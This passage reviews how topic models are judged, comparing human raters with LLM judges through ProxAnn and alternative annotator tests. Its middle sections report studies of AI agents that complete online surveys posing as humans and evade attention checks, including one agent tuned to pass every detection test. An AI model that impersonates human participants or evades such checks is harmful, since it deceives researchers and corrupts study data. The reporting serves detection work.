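Whether topics need expert judges depends on who will read them. Ordinary readers can judge topics from a newspaper, but they can't say whether a list of medical terms describes a real field of research. Experts may also cost less than researchers expect. The teachers received $35 for rating 100 news titles, or 35 cents per title. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation*, ten crowd workers each received 2 cents per comparison, for a total of 20 cents per comparison. The tasks differ, but one expert can cost about as much as a group of crowd workers.

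### Answers written by AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts, based on their keystrokes and a program that recognises AI-written text. Summarising is an unusually tempting task to hand over, though, and workers would save hardly any effort by copying six words into a chatbot to find an intruder.

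AI agents that operate a web browser weaken this protection because they can complete a whole study without a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Planted easy items may still catch careless people, but passing them no longer shows that a worker is human.

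Researchers disagree about how many AI agents take part in real studies. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a platform that monitors its members. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, recruited 5,200 people through ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Even these responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of AI agents. Differences in quality between human participants on different kinds of platform had an effect several times larger than that of agents.

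Prolific has an interest in this result. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, which Westwood says outsiders cannot check. Two people who wrote the reply to Westwood also have ties to the company. In a trial, the tool recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Zero false alarms in 124 surveys is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 2.4%.

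Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a more open check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried twelve tests on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that worked best. Only 2.4% of these people failed any of the five, while every commercial agent given simple instructions failed at least one. Online, failure rates ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among workers recruited through MTurk. These rates are higher than Gordon's, partly because the tests may also flag people who paste text or look up answers.

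Removing answers flagged as suspect can change a study's conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to complete surveys with AI, the average rating was 2.33 in the MTurk group and 0.86 in the in-person group. Without the flagged answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. This is probably an extreme case, since people who use AI for surveys are likely to find it acceptable. In word intrusion, agents running the same language model would probably often choose the same word, so high agreement is no longer good evidence of careful human work.

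### Defences that still work

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the most effective test for detecting software agents used typing patterns, such as an unusually even rhythm. Instructions visible only to software also worked well. One agent evaded every test it faced, but its designer had known all the tests in advance, so the researchers advise varying the tests from study to study. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

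Cost may not deter people from using AI agents to answer surveys for much longer. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine kinds of agent through a survey 40 times each. Three ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. No single check caught all nine. The bot detector reCAPTCHA flagged two every time and missed three every time. Written answers separated agents from people far better than timing or ratings did.

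Workers usually answer word intrusion and rating tasks just by clicking, so there is no typing or text to examine. Asking them to name the theme of a few topics in their own words would provide both.

Fast completion may be a less reliable sign of AI use than researchers expect. Of 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen AI-written answers, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's surveys were, if anything, slower, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6 for other participants. Only 67% of them correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the instructions, compared with 91% of other participants. Current chatbots answered that question easily, so these workers had probably clicked through it themselves. Simple comprehension questions therefore remain useful for catching them.

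Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected AI use, but 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Asking people not to use AI lowered the suspected rate on Prolific from 8% to 0%, a difference of four people that could be due to chance. The request did affect AI agents, as Anthropic's Claude refused the survey in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent completed only 7 of 30. Agents that completed one of the surveys nearly always admitted using AI when asked. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend including both the request and the question, but people who used AI may lie about it.

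Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that watching participants over a video call offers the strongest assurance. But it takes far more staff time and raises privacy concerns. For most studies, the choice of platform matters more. MTurk, where Chang and colleagues ran the first intrusion tests, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so many researchers who want to repeat the older experiments will have to recruit elsewhere.

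## Language models as substitutes for human judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to do the judging task in place of a person. Some crowd workers already use chatbots to do their tasks. An LLM judge is fast and cheap enough to score every topic of every model, and unlike NPMI, it can follow the same instructions as human judges. Researchers still have to check whether its answers match human ones.

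### Word intrusion and ratings by chatbot

Rahimi, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics*, gave versions of both older topic tasks to GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the rating task, they listed a topic's words and asked how useful the words would be for finding documents on a single subject, much as Newman and colleagues had asked people. They asked for a rating on a three-point scale but set "useless" at 0 and the best score at 3, which allows four scores.

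Their intrusion task, unlike the human one, has no planted intruder. They asked the model to name the topic in one word and list every word that didn't belong. The score is 1 minus the share of words it listed, averaged over topics, so a topic with three rejected words out of ten scores 0.7. Without a planted word there is no right answer, and a strict judge gives every topic a low score. GPT-3.5 was very strict, rejecting more than three quarters of the topic words from a 20-topic LDA model of newsgroup messages, for an average score of 0.225.

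The two tasks could also rank models differently. LDA had a better average rating than the Embedded Topic Model (1.3 compared with 0.7, with 20 topics each) but a worse intrusion score (0.225 compared with 0.452). The requests cost less than a dollar in total.

Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues also had language models do both tasks in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2023). In *PROXANN* (2025), Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues describe this line of work's correlations with human judgments as mixed, and say that the standard coherence scores did better in some cases. Hoyle also worked on the 2023 study.

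Both tasks show the judge only a topic's top words. In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (2024), Yang, Zhao and colleagues also used the documents. They had a language model and a topic model each produce keywords for the same text, then scored the topic model by how well its keywords matched the language model's. The language model's keywords matched people's keywords well on only one of two collections. Hoyle and colleagues object that this method does not show whether the documents in a topic belong together.

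### Naming a topic and applying the name

ProxAnn, the method that Hoyle and colleagues propose, copies what researchers do with a topic model. They read some of a topic's documents, decide what the topic is about, and use that category for other documents. The human version has three steps:

1. The worker sees a topic's 15 top words and seven documents in which it is prominent, and writes a name for the category.
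2. The worker sees seven more documents, one at a time, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits the category. The topic's share ranges from high in some of these documents to almost zero in one.
3. The worker ranks the same seven documents by how well they represent the category.

A topic scores well if people rank the documents in the same order as the model's topic shares do, as measured by Kendall's tau. For the first step, the researchers did not simply take the documents with the highest shares, because these can make a topic look too narrow. For example, a topic about gun control might seem to be about banning one type of rifle.

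They used 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. For each collection, they compared 50-topic versions of LDA, BERTopic and the contextualised topic model, a neural model that uses document vectors from a language model. (It is usually abbreviated CTM, as is the unrelated correlated topic model.) They tested eight topics from each model, matched across the three models by subject. At least four Prolific workers with college degrees judged each topic. The ranking step included an Amazon review of kitchen sponges to catch careless workers.

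The table shows the workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha and averaged over the eight topics.

| Model | Wikipedia, fit | Wikipedia, ranking | Bills, fit | Bills, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Contextualised topic model | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

In a pilot, the researchers replaced the topics with six clusters based on Wikipedia's own categories, and agreement rose to 0.80 for fit and 0.86 for ranking. They conclude that the task is clear and that low agreement probably indicates a poor topic. This conclusion is less certain for the bills, which the pilot did not include and may be harder to read. The instructions may also have raised agreement. The researchers told workers to give the answers they thought most others would agree with, and workers earned a $1.50 bonus if their ranking had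 a correlation above 0.75 with the others' average.

Workers disagreed about one BERTopic topic from the bills because it was broad. Its top words include *student*, *school*, *education* and *higher*. One worker named it "K-12 federal education legislation" and another "High School Student Initiative", while a third included education after high school. For a bill on community colleges, the published average and spread imply that the four workers gave scores of 1, 1, 3 and 5.

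On the Wikipedia articles, people's answers matched LDA's topic shares best and BERTopic's worst. For several BERTopic topics, the correlation was negative. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that LDA, by then more than twenty years old, does at least as well as the newer models.

Eight topics per model is a small sample. The measure also puts BERTopic at a disadvantage, because its topic shares are approximations added after clustering. In its topic about horse and dog breeds, people gave the article on the Field Spaniel an average fit of 4.57 out of 5, but the topic's share was only 0.34. When the test was only whether a document belonged to the topic, with a human score of 4 or 5 counted as yes, BERTopic tended to agree with people more than the other models did. Someone who only wants to sort documents into groups might therefore prefer BERTopic.

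### The same steps for a language model

The LLM judge gets shorter instructions than the human judges but sees the same words and example documents, and it also starts by naming the category. For the fit step, the researchers average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it assigns 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the result is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4.

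Ranking seven documents at once was too complicated for a prompt, so the language model compares them in pairs. It judges each of the 21 pairs in both orders, in case it favours whichever document comes first. A statistical model then turns the results into a score for each document. The researchers run the procedure five times and average the answers.

The larger language models' answers as judges usually correlated with people's at a tau of about 0.5 or more, often as high as the correlation between one person's answers and the other people's. The small Llama 3.1 8B did poorly.

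Tau can make the agreement look worse than it is. For a topic about taxes on alcohol, GPT-4o mini's tau with the human answers was only 0.48, although the model and the people identified the same two of the seven documents as poor fits. People gave the documents average scores of 5.00, 4.75, 4.75, 5.00, 2.00, 4.75 and 1.00, and GPT-4o mini gave them 4.77, 4.13, 5.00, 4.98, 1.94, 4.99 and 1.01. The low tau comes from the order of the other five documents, which people considered almost equally good.

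### The alternative annotator test

Correlation can also overstate agreement, because a judge that scores everything too low can still correlate perfectly with people. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models score answers to questions. Thirty-six correlated with the average human score at 0.80 or higher, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another, or better.

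*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a yes-or-no test of whether a model can replace a human judge. The test needs at least three people who have judged the same items. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model's judgments or that person's are closer to those of the rest of the group.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo give a document fit scores of 2, 4 and 5, and the model gives it 4. We can compare the model with Ana by measuring each one's distance from Ben and Cleo, defined as the root mean squared difference in scores. The model's distance is √((0² + 1²)/2) = 0.71, and Ana's is √((2² + 3²)/2) = 2.55.

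| Person left out | Other two scores | Model's distance | Person's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2) | 4 and 5 | 0.71 | 2.55 | Model |
| Ben (4) | 2 and 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
| Cleo (5) | 2 and 4 | 1.41 | 2.24 | Model |

The researcher repeats this for every document. Suppose that over 100 documents the model is closer than Ana 35 times, Ana is closer 25 times, and they tie 40 times. Ties count for both sides, so the model does at least as well as Ana on 75% of documents, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 65%.

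A t-test then checks whether the model's percentage is significantly higher than Ana's minus a margin, ε, which accounts for the model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes this test with a margin of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.006) but would fail without a margin (p ≈ 0.10).

The researcher does the same for Ben and Cleo, with a correction for testing several people at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of the three people, which means at least two. Researchers can compare different LLM judges using the average of each model's three percentages, called the average advantage probability.

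Because of the margin, a model can pass with enough documents even if people are slightly closer to the group than the model is. Passing therefore means that the model is an acceptable replacement for one person, given the savings, but not necessarily better.

The test also favours answers near the middle. If the other two people give a document 1 and 5, a model that gives it 3 has a distance of 2 from their scores, while a person who gives it 5 has a distance of 2.83. Calderon and colleagues prove that, with this distance, the ideal judge gives the average of the human scores. ProxAnn probably benefits from this because its scores are fractional, averaged over five runs.

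### Results for documents and for topics

Each ProxAnn worker judged only seven documents, too few for the test. Hoyle and colleagues therefore combined the answers of workers who had judged different topics and treated them as one person's judgments of all 168 documents in a collection. They repeated the test with ten random combinations. The table shows the average advantage probability for some of the judges. Ties are rare with fractional scores, so a value of about 0.5 means the model and a person did equally well.

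| Judge | Wikipedia, fit | Wikipedia, ranking | Bills, fit | Bills, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B passed the test in all four cases. They also passed when the researchers treated each topic as a single item and used a test suited to small samples. But when the researchers combined the workers differently, which gave more combined workers with fewer topics each, neither model's results for whole topics were significant.

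Developers usually want to know which topics are good, so the researchers also compared rankings of topics. They scored each topic by how well a judge's answers matched the topic model's shares, then compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from the average human answers. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The last row compares one person with the average of the others.

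| Ranking by | Wikipedia, fit | Bills, fit | Wikipedia, ranking | Bills, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One person | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

NPMI had essentially no correlation with the human ranking. This is a problem for developers who use it to choose a topic model, but it doesn't show that NPMI fails to measure coherence. The ranking depends on how well a topic's share of each document matches people's judgments of the documents. That match can be poor even when the topic's top words are coherent, as with Bhatia and colleagues' word clusters.

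The language models did about as well as one person, but that is a low standard. A tau of 0.09 means one person and the others put only about 55% of pairs of topics in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A judge can match that and still be a poor guide to which topics are best. The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.1 to 0.2, so most differences between language models in the table could be due to chance.

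The judges did better at ranking the three topic models as a whole. Their ranking matched the human ranking for the Wikipedia articles and was generally close to it for the bills.

### Neuron descriptions and newer models

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) use the alternative annotator test on LLM judges of neuron descriptions. They split a neuron's weights into parts and describe each part in words. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sees a passage that activates a neuron and picks which of five descriptions best explains the activation. Four of the descriptions belong to other neurons. In a second task, Gemini 3 Flash decides which of two descriptions better explains an activation.

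Three graduate students did 50 items of each task. On the first task, the model's average advantage probability was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the students, and the model beat two of the three. On the second, the averages were 0.897 and 0.885, and the model beat all three. The second difference is less than one item in 50, so the model's three wins depend on the margin of 0.15. The result supports the claim that the model is not much worse than a graduate student, but does not show that it is better.

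The broadest evidence on 2026 models comes from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). Its version of the test works even when different people judge different items, as in ProxAnn. For each item, the test randomly replaces one of three human answers with the model's, then measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The model passes if disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, rises by significantly less than 10%. For example, if people alone have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group's alpha must be significantly above 0.56.

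They tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of which was about topics. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, the models passed in 95 (47%). This second count is generous because choosing the best method after seeing the results gives a model several chances to pass by luck. By that count, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

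The task often mattered more than the model. On a dataset of restaurant reviews, every judge passed, including a Llama model with only three billion parameters. On a dataset about loneliness, none passed, although people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90. A good result on one task is little reason to trust a model on another.

One dataset consisted of small photographs with known correct answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

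### Objections to substitution

An LLM judge replaces one person, but a good human study uses several people, whose disagreement is informative. The scores of 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the bill on community colleges showed that people understood the topic in different ways. A single score of 2.5 from a language model would look like mild agreement that the bill was a poor fit. Hoyle and colleagues call this a primary limitation of their method and plan to model disagreement directly.

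Researchers could run the judge several times and see how much its answers vary. If it names a topic differently each time, the topic may well be too broad. But this variation comes from one model's uncertainty, which need not resemble the differences between readers. Omar and colleagues suggest two stricter tests. One also rejects a model that makes the answers more uniform than people's, and the other requires the model to pass separately within each group of people. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four language models passed when the researchers pooled everyone's answers, but only one passed within all 13 demographic groups.

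A language model may also know more than the intended reader. For example, it would probably know the words in the topic about fungi and rate the topic higher than readers who don't know them. Extra knowledge can also make a judge too specific. For a topic about baseball, people chose labels such as "American baseball league", while GPT-4o mini chose "Major League Baseball Players and Achievements". People then gave articles about four baseball players the maximum fit score of 5. GPT-4o mini gave 5.00 to the article about the famous hitter Barry Bonds but only 3.22 to the one about the much less famous pitcher Bobo Holloman, perhaps because its label included "Achievements".

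Prompting can reduce this problem, and ProxAnn's prompt tells the model to imitate a human judge. The model's knowledge is an advantage when the readers are specialists. In both cases, researchers should test the model against the people who will use the topics. Passing a test against crowd workers is weak evidence that the model can replace a doctor or a lawyer.

An LLM judge may also share biases with the system it judges. BERTopic and the contextualised topic model both use language models to represent documents, so an LLM judge might rate their groupings higher than a reader would. ProxAnn's results show no sign of a large bias of this kind. On the Wikipedia articles, the LLM judges and people ranked the three topic models in the same order, with LDA, the only one that doesn't use a language model, in first place. But three topic models are too few to rule out a smaller bias.

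In the neuron study, one Gemini model wrote the new descriptions and another Gemini model judged them. The new descriptions beat those from two other methods in most comparisons. A preference for Gemini's writing could have helped them against one method, whose descriptions came from a different system. Such a preference cannot easily explain the wins against the other method, because the same Gemini model wrote both sets of descriptions. Using a judge model from a different company would be a simple further check, but it would not help with mistakes that the judge shares with people. Omar and colleagues point out that no test based on human answers can detect those mistakes.

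Finally, a metric that matches past human answers may not match human judgments of new kinds of output, as happened when NPMI was used on neural topic models. A language model may also have seen a public dataset during training, including the human answers, and would then do better on it than on new material. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiments.

Repeating the test on the new output is the remedy, and it need not be expensive. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items, though the test often required 100 to 150 at their smallest margin, and Omar and colleagues found about 100 were often enough. At ProxAnn's rates, paying four people to judge each of 24 topics would cost about $360 to $410 before bonuses and fees. A language model can then judge another 24 topics in less than an hour.
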